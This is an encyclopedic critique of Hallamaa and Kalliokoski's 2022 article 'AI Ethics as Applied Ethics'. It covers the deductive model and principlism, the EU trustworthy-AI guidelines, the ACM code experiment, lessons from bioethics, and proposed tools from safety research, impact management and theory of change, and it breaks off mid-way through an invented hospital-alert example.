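# Jaana Hallamaa and Taina Kalliokoski's "AI Ethics as Applied Ethics" (2022)

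## The article and the kind of AI ethics it criticises

*AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (2022) is an article by the Finnish social ethicists Jaana Hallamaa and Taina Kalliokoski about the ethical guidelines that governments, companies and professional bodies have written for artificial intelligence. They argue that these guidelines have changed little in practice. They suggest that one reason may be the guidelines' underlying idea of ethics, in which designers work out what to do by applying a general principle to the case at hand. Bioethicists disputed that idea decades ago, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski want AI ethics to learn from the dispute and to borrow working methods from fields such as safety research.

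Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's thesis is that the guidelines' idea of ethics "may be" one of several reasons why the guidelines have had only modest influence. In the same introduction, they also set out to show that this idea is too narrow and partly inconsistent. That is a separate claim, because the idea could be too narrow even if engineers ignore the guidelines for other reasons, such as deadlines or a lack of enforcement. Both claims depend on the guidelines actually containing this idea of ethics.

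### The authors and the project

Hallamaa has been professor of social ethics at the University of Helsinki since August 2002, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. She is a theologian who first studied the racist theology of South Africa's whites-only Reformed Church and later turned to bioethics and social ethics, according to Women of Learning's profile *Jaana Hallamaa*. She has therefore worked in bioethics, the field the article uses for its main comparison. The University of Helsinki's interview with both of them, *Artificial intelligence can optimise life, but we should accept human fragility*, describes Kalliokoski as a postdoctoral researcher in social ethics. Both worked at the Faculty of Theology when the article came out.

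Hallamaa had made part of this criticism in September 2020, in *Ethics in AI research*, a post written with the sociologist Karoliina Snell for the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). They observed that anyone can easily declare a commitment to an abstract list of values, but that it is hard to tell what acting on those values would require. They responded by listing what researchers owe to society, to the people they study and to the scientific community. The 2022 article also blames a theory of ethics for the gap between ideals and daily work, which the post did not do.

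ETAIROS, short for "Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society", funded the article. The project involved five Finnish institutions, led by Tampere University, and ran from June 2019 to August 2025, according to *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society* by VTT, Finland's technical research centre and one of the five. The Research Council of Finland's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)* lists tested design processes for ethical AI and "empirically justified governance approaches" among the project's practical aims. The article fits these aims well because it examines whether principles have any effect in practice.

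*Frontiers in Computer Science* received the manuscript in September 2021, accepted it in January 2022 and published it on 7 April 2022, in a special issue on the governance of AI. Rebekah Rousi of the University of Vaasa edited the article. She also wrote the issue's editorial, *Governance AI ethics* (2022), with Saariluoma and Nieminen. Like the article, the editorial acknowledges ETAIROS funding. The issue thus had ties to the article's funder, but the article's two reviewers, José Juan Cañas of Granada and Bernd Carsten Stahl of De Montfort University, worked outside the consortium. The article spends pages on the history of bioethics that a philosophy journal would have cut, partly because two ethicists from a theology faculty were writing for people who study human–computer interaction.

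### Applied ethics, the deductive model and principlism

Applied ethics is the part of ethics that deals with practical moral problems in a field such as medicine, business or technology. Its questions include whether a doctor may switch off a ventilator and whether a bank may let a program refuse loans. "Applied" can mean simply that the questions are practical. It can also describe a method in which someone takes an existing moral theory and applies it to a problem, much as an engineer applies physics to a bridge.

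The deductive model is the view that the method works. Practical answers follow from a general theory or set of principles once someone supplies the facts of the case. A simple example has three steps:

- Principle: nobody may use a system that discriminates unfairly between people.
- Fact: this recruitment program gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, and for no good reason.
- Conclusion: the company may not use this program.

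The logic is valid, but most of the moral judgment went into the second line, where somebody had to decide that the difference in scores was unfair, and the principle didn't help with that decision. The model has a more serious problem when two principles apply at once. To find out whether a program discriminates by ethnic origin, a company usually needs data on the ethnic origin of the people it scores, but a principle of privacy requires it to collect as little of that data as possible. Each principle leads to a valid conclusion, but the conclusions conflict, and deduction can't settle which principle should take priority.

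The third term is principlism, which Hallamaa and Kalliokoski use in an unusual way. They use it for the approach that links theory and practice by applying the theory's basic values and principles to the problem at hand, which makes it nearly a synonym for the deductive model. In bioethics the word more often refers to the approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who work from four principles (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice) that are more specific than a moral theory and more general than a rule. Their followers weigh these principles against one another and don't claim to derive the answer from them. So a document can be principlist in the common sense, because it starts from a short list of principles, without being deductive. This possibility matters for the European guidelines, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's usage makes it easy to miss.

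### What the authors count as "AI Ethics"

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski use "AI Ethics" to mean guidelines, declarations, codes and checklists. These range from high-profile statements by government bodies to rules of thumb for users and practical lists that companies, professional associations and non-profit organisations write for designers. The authors leave out academic philosophers' work on AI, though they discuss several of those philosophers, so their criticism is directed at the documents rather than at the philosophy of AI.

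Hallamaa and Kalliokoski attribute two shared assumptions to the documents. The first is a will to develop AI responsibly, which they infer from how similar the texts are. The second is that a text improves the world by stating values and principles, which the people who work with AI then use to detect and solve moral problems. The inference to a shared will is weak, because similar wording may equally come from drafters copying one another or from companies that want to avoid regulation, and they later warn that ethics can serve as whitewash. Their argument only requires that the documents share the second assumption.

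Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think that the guidelines already are applied ethics, but of too narrow a kind. The article's title can be misread as a proposal that AI ethics should become applied ethics. The editors of the special issue, Rousi, Saariluoma and Nieminen, came close to this reading when they credited the article with stressing the need to embed AI ethics within applied ethics. They are partly right, since Hallamaa and Kalliokoski keep the label and speak of strengthening AI ethics as applied ethics. But Hallamaa and Kalliokoski look to systems theory, safety research, impact assessment and the theory of change to strengthen it, and never ask for more moral theory. The article ends with the hope that AI ethics might become "less philosophical".

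### The European guidelines of 2019

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski examine one example at length, the "Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI". They chose it because they consider it the most extensive attempt so far at an ethical tool for AI development, and the most prestigious, since it served as an ethical framework for the EU's proposed AI law. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guidelines, which are not officially an EU document. The European Commission set up the group as an independent panel in June 2018 (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*), and Nathalie Smuha coordinated it. The group released a draft for consultation in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and published the final text on 8 April 2019.

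The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Starting from fundamental rights, they set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand and question what a system does. (The draft had five, the four of Beauchamp and Childress plus explicability. The final text dropped beneficence as a separate principle.) From the principles the expert group moves to seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

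- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and humans oversee the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance: this covers the quality and integrity of data as well as who may have access to it;
- transparency: developers can trace and explain decisions, and people know that they are dealing with an AI system;
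- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all, regardless of disability;
- societal and environmental well-being: future generations and other living beings count too;
- accountability: auditors can assess algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress.

The level below the requirements is an assessment list, a set of questions that developers and users of a system ask themselves. For instance, the principle of fairness becomes the requirement of non-discrimination, which in turn becomes a question about whether the developer has a procedure for avoiding unfair bias.

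Hallamaa and Kalliokoski describe the document as a mechanism for bringing moral ideals into the lives of citizens and societies. In their account, the top level consists of ideals, which supply the basis for a good and virtuous life and the concepts for noticing what is morally relevant in a situation. The next level contains guides to deliberation, meant to make designers and users think before they act, and a criterion for choosing acceptable goals and actions. Checklists and rules of thumb then make the search for moral flaws routine. Finally, someone reviews the choices and their results afterwards. Two strategic norms apply throughout, to maximise the benefits of AI and to prevent or minimise its risks.

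This is a fair sketch of the structure, but a very general one. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's analysis does not name any of the four principles or go through the seven requirements. It also does not trace any principle to a decision that a designer would have to make, which would have been the most direct way to show where the mechanism fails.

They also remark that the guidelines serve two "moral anthropologies", or pictures of what human beings are and what is good for them. One is *homo economicus*, the economic competitor, who wants Europe to succeed against the United States and China. The other is the bearer of the European humanist tradition, for whom AI should serve welfare, freedom and the common good. The expert group joins the two by predicting that ethical AI will earn trust, and that trust will give European products an advantage in the world market. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics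 Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already tied Europe's ethical approach to its global competitiveness.

The observation is shrewd about the politics of the document, whose two aims conflict if the prediction fails in some market and a less scrupulous product sells better. It is less convincing as a point about the document's view of human nature. A government can want its companies to prosper without believing that people are by nature economic competitors. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski do not develop the remark, and their own proposals rely on a similar hope that responsible conduct will be profitable.

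### Do the guidelines work by deduction?

Much in the European text supports Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's reading. The expert group describes AI ethics as a subfield of applied ethics and arranges its guidance in layers from the most abstract to the most concrete. In the European Commission's summary, the assessment list "operationalises" the requirements and helps to verify their application, and the final version of July 2020 "translates" the guidelines into a checklist for self-assessment. A developer who saw only the checklist could well conclude that the moral thinking was finished and only compliance remained.

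The expert group rejects that conclusion in the guidelines. It states that its principles may conflict, as in predictive policing, which may reduce crime through surveillance that restricts liberty. It calls the principles abstract and says that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right solution from them alone. Practitioners should use evidence to reason about trade-offs, and if no acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. The group notes that a program for recommending music raises different concerns from one that proposes medical treatment. It also says that no ethics code can replace ethical reasoning, which must stay sensitive to contextual details that general guidelines cannot capture. These points resemble bioethicists' objections to deduction, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski do not mention that the guidelines include them.

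Practical experience also had some influence on the lower layers. From June to December 2019, the expert group had organisations try out the assessment list and collected their feedback through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum before issuing the final version. This bottom-up revision changed the assessment list but not the principles.

It is also hard to generalise from this one text to the whole genre. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's other main example is *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE, which sets five goals, including respect for human rights and the accountability of designers. They themselves report that IEEE backed the goals with technical standards, metrics and an anonymous channel for reporting violations. The reporting channel is an institution of roughly the sort that critics of bare principles tend to ask for, and it does not require anyone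 to deduce anything.

The premise is therefore too strong. The European guidelines are principlist in the ordinary sense, but they do not claim that answers follow from principles and facts. A weaker version of the premise does hold, which is that the guidelines settle the general norms first and then hand them to practitioners. They tell practitioners to use judgement where the norms conflict or don't cover a case, but give little instruction in how to do it. An engineer with the recruitment program from the earlier example would learn from them that fairness and privacy can conflict, and that the trade-off must be justified and recorded, but would still have to decide how to make it.

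## The argument from weak results and from bioethics

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski do not set out their argument in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI ethics guidelines have had little effect on what developers do.
2. The usual remedies keep the deductive model, so they will probably disappoint as well.
3. Bioethicists found the deductive model wanting and revised it.
4. So the deductive model may be part of the reason why the guidelines have had little effect.

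Hallamaa and Kalliokoski write "may", and the qualification is necessary because they are arguing by analogy. They argue that bioethics, a neighbouring field, had the same idea of ethics, ran into trouble with it and changed it. The strength of the analogy depends on how alike the two fields are and on whether the change of method made bioethics influential.

### Do ethical codes change what developers decide?

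The most direct evidence comes from *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. Two resembled public scandals, one over an engineer who took self-driving car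 code home from Waymo and the other over software that Volkswagen used to cheat in diesel emissions tests.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. In some scenarios it could hardly have made one. Only one of the 34 students without the code chose to download the company's data to work at home, and none of the 29 with it did. The groups differed more in other scenarios, such as the one on collecting user data, where 28% of the students with the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those without it. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%. These differences may be due to chance, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

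McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski leave out the second limitation when they report a negligible influence on the engineers' "work". The control group had also just heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. It shows that giving people a code to read during a questionnaire has no large effect on their answers. It did not test an AI guideline or the effect of working for years under an enforced code. Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results. Several found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and others found no effect.

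Another result would have supported Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's criticism of top-down ethics better than the one they cite. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them was willing to build the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing (p = .013). Knowing about a particular case was therefore associated with a different decision, whereas reading a code was not. However, the students who knew about the scandal may have differed from the rest in other ways, since this knowledge was not randomly assigned.

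Other texts, including *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), rely on the same experiment, so there are fewer studies behind the reports of weak effects than there are texts reporting them. In several newer studies, researchers asked practitioners about their work instead of testing a code of ethics. In the survey behind *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), most respondents reported moderate or good knowledge of ethical principles, but around 30% never worked with experts from fields such as ethics or law. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites research in which computing students had learned ethical theories but seldom used them in their decisions, and other research in which engineers noticed an ethical problem but lacked the power to fix it. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites studies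 that found that codes like the ACM's contain too little that developers can act on.

Developers have also begun to write ethical expectations into the files that instruct AI coding agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) compared such files with Australia's AI ethics principles and found that the files' ethical statements mostly concern developers, and much less the end users and wider society that the principles also cover.

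Guidelines, then, have had little documented effect. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) still called the data on how organisations apply principles limited. But this does not show that guidelines have had little effect, and none of these studies isolates the deductive model as the cause of the weak results.

### The remedies the authors reject

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski discuss several proposals for improving AI ethics. Thilo Hagendorff wants families, schools and companies to cultivate virtues so that people of good character build AI. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski reply that this would take a long time and have uncertain effects, and they cite philosophers who doubt that character explains much of what people do. Luciano Floridi wants to hold everyone who contributes causally to a collective outcome accountable for it. They object that this also depends on teaching individuals to act morally, while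 engineers spend years learning to think in ways that leave ethics out, and a list of principles is unlikely to overcome that training. They also object that an oath for technologists modelled on the Hippocratic Oath gives no advice on how to find time for moral reflection in a hectic company. Jessica Morley and colleagues offer checklists for the whole design process. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski raise no separate objection to these, but they add that companies seldom encourage staff to voice moral concerns.

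Hallamaa and Kalliokoski object that all these remedies still treat ethics as the application of a general notion to practice. This objection is hard to accept for virtue ethics. Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, recommend virtues as teaching goals partly because rules cannot cover every situation. Their students would practise noticing, for example, that a self-driving car may detect pedestrians with darker skin less reliably, until such attention became a habit. Whether or not this training works, it does not consist of deducing conclusions from a general notion.

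The rejected remedies do share a focus on the individual, as Hallamaa and Kalliokoski recognise, but this is a different fault and suggests a different remedy. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, independent ethical audits, and an ethics of organisations in place of an ethics of professionals. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski mention these proposals only in a footnote, without discussion, although these proposals would have been much harder to dismiss on these grounds.

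### How bioethicists moved away from deduction

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's history of the dispute draws heavily on Jennifer Flynn's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Theory and Bioethics*. When bioethics took shape in the early 1970s, many philosophers hoped to solve its problems with the major moral theories, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on welfare, or Kantian ethics, which starts from duties. But they could not agree on which theory was right, and the public had no reason to accept the one a particular ethicist favoured. Arthur Caplan added in 1980 that applying a theory presupposes agreement on what the moral problem is, and people in a hospital often disagree about that.

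Casuists proposed starting from cases instead. A casuist looks for a similar case in which the right answer is clear, and asks whether the differences between the two matter. This suits doctors and nurses, who already think in cases, and it lets people with different theories work together. Critics objected that no description of a case, however detailed, is enough to reach a verdict without a normative premise. Comparing cases also requires a normative premise, to determine which similarities are relevant. It is relevant that two patients both refused treatment, for example, but not that both have brown hair. Moderate casuists accepted principles for this purpose, while radical ones held that principles only summarise people's judgements about cases.

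Hallamaa and Kalliokoski present mid-level principles as the solution that came next, and they date Beauchamp and Childress's four principles to 1984. But the first edition of Beauchamp and Childress's book appeared in 1979, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes casuistry as partly a reaction to it. That edition contained a diagram in which theory justified principles, principles justified rules, and rules justified judgements about cases. Casuists attacked this apparently one-way justification, and Beauchamp and Childress gave it up in later editions. The order of events matters for AI ethics because it means that bioethicists moved away from deduction by changing how they used a short list of principles, not by adopting one.

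They now use it in two main ways. Specification means narrowing a principle until it fits the situation, so that "respect autonomy" might become "follow a competent adult's informed refusal of treatment". Balancing means deciding which principle weighs more when two conflict. The principles have no fixed ranking, and each is binding unless a weightier one overrides it. Both rest on reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls described in 1971, in which people adjust principles, judgements about cases and background beliefs until they fit together. Critics of this revision include John Arras, who asked what is still distinctive about a principle-based approach once its principles are as open to change as everything else.

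### A patient on a ventilator

Suppose a woman is in intensive care with severe brain damage. A ventilator keeps her alive, and her doctors think it very unlikely that she will regain consciousness. She once told her sister that she would never want to live like this. Her husband wants the treatment to continue.

Someone who reasons by deduction might argue as follows:

- Principle: doctors must preserve life.
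- Fact: the ventilator preserves this patient's life.
- Conclusion: the doctors must leave it on.

But if the first line were "doctors must respect their patients' wishes", an equally valid argument would lead to the conclusion that the doctors must switch it off. To choose between the arguments, the ethicist needs a higher principle that ranks the two, so the dispute returns to moral theory.

An ethicist who seeks reflective equilibrium could begin with a judgement that almost everyone shares, that a conscious and competent patient may refuse a ventilator. This conflicts with the principle that doctors must preserve life, so the ethicist adds an exception for patients who have refused the treatment. The ethicist then tests the revised principle on the case of a man who will recover within a week but who once remarked, after a sad film, that he would hate to be on a machine. Hardly anyone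 would let him die because of that remark, so the principle must also require that the refusal be informed and settled, and that it cover the situation that has arisen. Background beliefs matter too. For instance, an ethicist who thinks that switching off a machine amounts to killing may need to reconsider the judgement about the conscious patient.

The doctors now need to ask how clearly the woman told her sister what she wanted, and how certain the prognosis is. If her wish was clear and the prognosis is firm, they should withdraw the ventilator despite the husband's objection. If she made only a vague remark, they have reason to wait. Someone who gave more weight to preserving life could still stop revising earlier and reach a different answer, so the method does not guarantee agreement. But it replaces a clash between two principles with questions that people can investigate, and it lets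 them revise the principle in light of the case.

Cases have changed basic concepts as well. Ventilators could keep the heart beating in people whose whole brain had stopped working, and doctors and lawmakers revised the definition of death in response. (Hallamaa and Kalliokoski mention this, but run it together with the permanent vegetative state, in which part of the brain still works and the patient is alive under the revised definition.)

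### Does agreement on answers refute deduction?

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think the strongest argument against the deductive view comes from bioethics. Bioethicists with different theories reach the same practical answers, and those who share a theory don't always agree in practice. If the answers came from the theories, bioethicists who disagreed about theory would also disagree about cases. They don't, so the answers must come from somewhere else. Stephen Toulmin made this point in 1981 after serving on a US commission on research with human subjects, whose members agreed fairly easily on difficult cases despite deep differences over theory. Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar argument in 1984.

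The inference has a gap, because different premises can entail the same conclusion. A utilitarian can deduce that secret experiments on patients are wrong because they cause harm and destroy trust in doctors, and a Kantian can deduce the same because the experiments use people merely as a means. Agreement would refute the deductive model only in cases where the theories really imply different answers, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski give no example of one. People who share a theory may reach different answers because they disagree about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a doubt about whether agreement between rival theorists is a reason to abandon the model. Very frequent agreement would still support a more modest argument, that rival theorists more plausibly share judgements about cases and fit their theories around them than reach the same answers through so many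 separate deductions.

Pierson and colleagues surveyed 824 US bioethicists for *Bioethicists Today* (2024) and found that their normative commitments predict their views on bioethical issues. This contradicts the 2022 article's unqualified claim that different theoretical assumptions have not led to different practical suggestions. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, bioethicists are fairly divided on medical aid in dying and on paying blood donors. But Schonfeld (2024) pointed out in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* that the respondents also agreed on a good deal. *Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research*, which draws on the same survey, reports areas of consensus on research ethics. Toulmin's commission dealt with research ethics, so its members may have agreed easily partly because of the subject. The survey also doesn't show that bioethicists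 deduce their practical views from theory. A bioethicist who already opposes abortion may choose a theory because it condemns abortion, and then the theory would predict the view without having produced it.

Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, hold that in applied ethics the choice of framework "clearly matters" for concrete outcomes. They note that AI guidelines stress transparency and fairness and refer to autonomy much less, whereas biomedical ethics centres on the patient's self-determination. A hospital that used an AI guideline to assess a diagnostic program might therefore ask first whether the program is transparent, while a medical ethicist would ask whether patients can refuse it. This doesn't quite contradict Toulmin, because he was talking about theories such as utilitarianism, and Heuser and colleagues' example compares lists of principles. A utilitarian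 and a Kantian could agree on a commission even though different lists lead assessors to focus on different issues. But if Heuser and colleagues are right, a guideline's contents affect decisions whether or not anyone applies it deductively.

Even a complete refutation of deduction would not refute mature principlism, because those who practise it specify and balance their principles. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wrongly cite Mittelstadt as someone who does not question the deductive view of bioethics. Mittelstadt argues that nobody can deduce practical requirements from mid-level principles without considering the technology and its context, and that each step needs its own justification. Mittelstadt shares much of their view of method but looks for the main problem elsewhere.

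### Method or institutions?

Mittelstadt attributes the weakness of AI principles to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of serving the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, while AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, stressed the doctor's duty to benefit patients, and later versions made more room for patients' own choices. The ACM's code is short and theoretical by comparison. Medicine has proven methods of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. Finally, medicine can hold people to account, since a negligent doctor may lose the licence to practise, whereas a programmer expelled from the ACM can keep programming.

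Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes, which found that having a code does not measurably reduce misconduct unless the organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. This fits the ACM experiment, which tested something close to a mere code, but it is a problem for Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's argument. If similar codes work when enforced and fail otherwise, the idea of ethics behind them is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though it could still be one of several. Mittelstadt, too, complains that words such as "fairness" hide disagreements which developers then have to resolve on their own, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski grant that codes lack enforcement.

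Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also grant that bioethics succeeded in one important respect, since nobody can now do medical research without at least a nominal ethical review. Judging by the dates, institutions probably deserve most of the credit for this. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. The US National Research Act of 1974, which made review boards a condition of federal research funding, followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses. The act came five years before the first edition of Beauchamp and Childress's book, and before the casuists attacked it. Bioethicists' later change of method therefore can't explain why researchers began to submit to review. It may have improved review boards' decisions, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski offer no evidence that it did.

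Hallamaa and Kalliokoski still have a reason to be wary of institutions. Drawing on critics such as Carl Elliott, they describe how bioethicists have taken jobs in hospitals, health agencies, drug companies and for-profit review boards. These jobs give bioethicists authority that may come from a committee seat rather than academic or clinical merit. They also create loyalty to the employer. Bioethicists start suggesting improvements to the system and stop asking whether it needs fundamental reform, which means giving up the critical role for which the field exists. This argument is about incentives, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski cite no measurements of how employment changes an ethicist's judgement.

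Interviews with AI ethics staff in industry, reported in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), lend it some support. These employees can make few decisions of their own. They can get products changed by appealing to regulation or product quality, but these appeals do little to address broader ethical concerns. They are limited because they depend on the company whose products they assess. An outside board with the power to stop a project would not depend on the company in the same way. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski ask whether ethics committees would improve AI but do not answer.

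## The tools the authors propose instead

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think that ethics can enter practice in three ways: by making people morally better, by setting and enforcing rules, or by showing people that decent conduct is in their own interest. In their view, AI guidelines rely mainly on the first two. They therefore try to develop the third by tying moral concerns to things developers already want, such as fewer accidents and results that match the plan. To do this, they use systems theory, safety research, impact management and the theory of change.

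### Socio-technical systems

A socio-technical system is one whose results depend on people, rules and organisations as well as on technology. Kudina and van de Poel's *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm used to detect welfare fraud. Whether the system treats people fairly depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. An engineer could therefore make the algorithm meet a statistical measure of fairness and still help build an unfair system.

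Hallamaa and Kalliokoski take three ideas from the theory of such systems:

- Emergence: a system has properties that none of its parts has alone, because they arise from the relations between the parts. In a traffic jam, every car may be working and every driver may be driving sensibly.
- Equifunctionality: different structures can produce the same function. A hospital can spot patients who are getting worse with software, or by sending nurses round more often.
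- Excluded reductionism: no single level of description captures the whole system. Someone who knew every line of the software would still not know how tired nurses use it.

These ideas explain why rules alone steer such systems poorly. Someone who writes a rule assumes that an action will have much the same effect each time, but people in a system adjust to one another and to the rule. A requirement that a human approve every automated decision may work well at 20 decisions an hour, but at 200 the human will probably approve them without checking.

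Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also call these systems non-deterministic, because their outcomes may change with the situation. But rules can take the situation into account, so a better reason to distrust them is that nobody can foresee every situation. Even so, traffic law governs a very large socio-technical system fairly well, and safety engineers write many rules too.

### Safety research

Safety research is the study of how accidents happen and how organisations keep complex work safe. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski describe four phases in its history. Researchers first blamed faulty machines. As machines became more reliable after the Second World War, researchers paid more attention to human error and to how people and machines interact. Disasters at nuclear and chemical plants in the 1980s led them to study organisations, and in recent decades they have studied whole systems.

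*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a crash that shows how much explanations of the same accident can differ. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay attentive. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. That finding gives engineers something to redesign, whereas blaming the driver leads to another warning to drivers.

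Hallamaa and Kalliokoski argue that many ethical codes still assume, as early accident models did, that the individual plays the main role. This is one of their best points, because it explains why drafters of codes so often address the conscience of a single designer, even though tools for studying organisations have existed for decades.

Researchers have also moved from preventing accidents to asking what keeps work going well. They use the term "resilience" for a system's ability to keep doing its main task when conditions change. Hallamaa recommended safety research in an earlier paper, *What Could Safety Research Contribute to Technology Design?* (2021), which draws on three approaches. According to normal accident theory, some systems are so complex and tightly linked that accidents are bound to happen. Other researchers study high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations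 with few accidents and where staff report small irregularities early. The third approach is "just culture", in which staff can admit honest mistakes without fear of punishment, so others can learn from them.

The 2022 article names such traditions but gives no procedure for using them. Dobbe offers one, based on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Designers first identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to an accident under the worst conditions. They then set constraints to keep the system out of those states. The human or machine controlling the process needs the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, an adequate model of the process, and a goal that includes the safety constraints.

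Dobbe applies this method to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring system. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and took no account of what a false accusation does to a family. But Dobbe analysed the case after the harm was known, so the analysis doesn't show that officials using the method beforehand would have found the hazard or acted on it.

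### Impact management and the conference rule

In impact management, an organisation routinely measures and improves its effects on people and the environment. Practitioners ask what changed, for whom, whether the change was for better or worse, and what caused it. They compare the results with the plan, since even well-planned work can harm people who had no part in it.

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski see a similar procedure in a rule that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced in 2020. Researchers had to add a statement to their papers on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons to expect poor statements. Even social scientists find it hard to foresee the uses of basic research, and the researchers had little guidance and tight deadlines.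 Their employers might also prefer to hear about benefits.

Prunkl and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". Applicants who looked further had involved specialists from other fields.

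After a year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that prompts authors to think about negative impacts, and let them discuss these anywhere in the paper (NeurIPS, 2021). Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found such a discussion in 32.9% of the 2021 papers. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five papers had put one into practice.

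Under its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026), the conference still requires the checklist but not a separate section on impacts. ICML, another large conference, has since introduced its own impact statement, according to the blog post *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024).

The NeurIPS rule is a poor example of impact management. Researchers wrote forecasts after finishing their research, and nobody had to check later whether the forecasts came true. The rule also left the task to individual researchers, which Hallamaa and Kalliokoski criticise in other remedies. The disappointing statements are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a company regularly measured the effects of a system in use. They do count against the hope, which Hallamaa and Kalliokoski share, that writing such statements would make ethical reflection a habit. Once the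 statement became optional, two thirds of papers had none, though some of these were theoretical papers with little to report.

### Theory of change

A theory of change is an explicit account of how and why an action should bring about a desired result. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski attribute the term to Carol Weiss, who in 1995 challenged the designers of complex community programmes to state how they expected their work to lead to change. Stating their assumptions let designers see which ones had failed and claim credit for results that their work had produced.

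Planners usually start from the long-term goal and work backwards. At each step, they ask what must be in place before that step can happen, until they reach something they can do now. They write down the assumption behind each link and decide how to check it.

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski could have applied this to the guidelines themselves. For a guideline to reduce the number of unfair recruitment programs, for example, developers must read it, recognise the problem in their own work, know a better design, and have the time and authority to build it. The experiment on the ACM code tested only whether reading a code changes what people say they would do. If the obstacle is developers' lack of authority, improving their moral reasoning won't remove it.

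Planners can use a theory of change without contradicting the claim that nobody can predict what socio-technical systems will do. The theory is a prediction, but they can treat it as a hypothesis and revise it when measurements go against it. They therefore need something like impact management to supply the measurements.

### An illustration: alerts in a hospital

This example and its numbers are invented, because Hallamaa and Kalliokoski do not work through a case. A hospital buys a program that alerts nurses when a patient is likely to get dangerously worse. Fifty patients a month do get dangerously worse, and nurses on their rounds have been noticing 30 of them in time. In tests, the program flags 40 of the 50, along with 160 patients who are in no danger.

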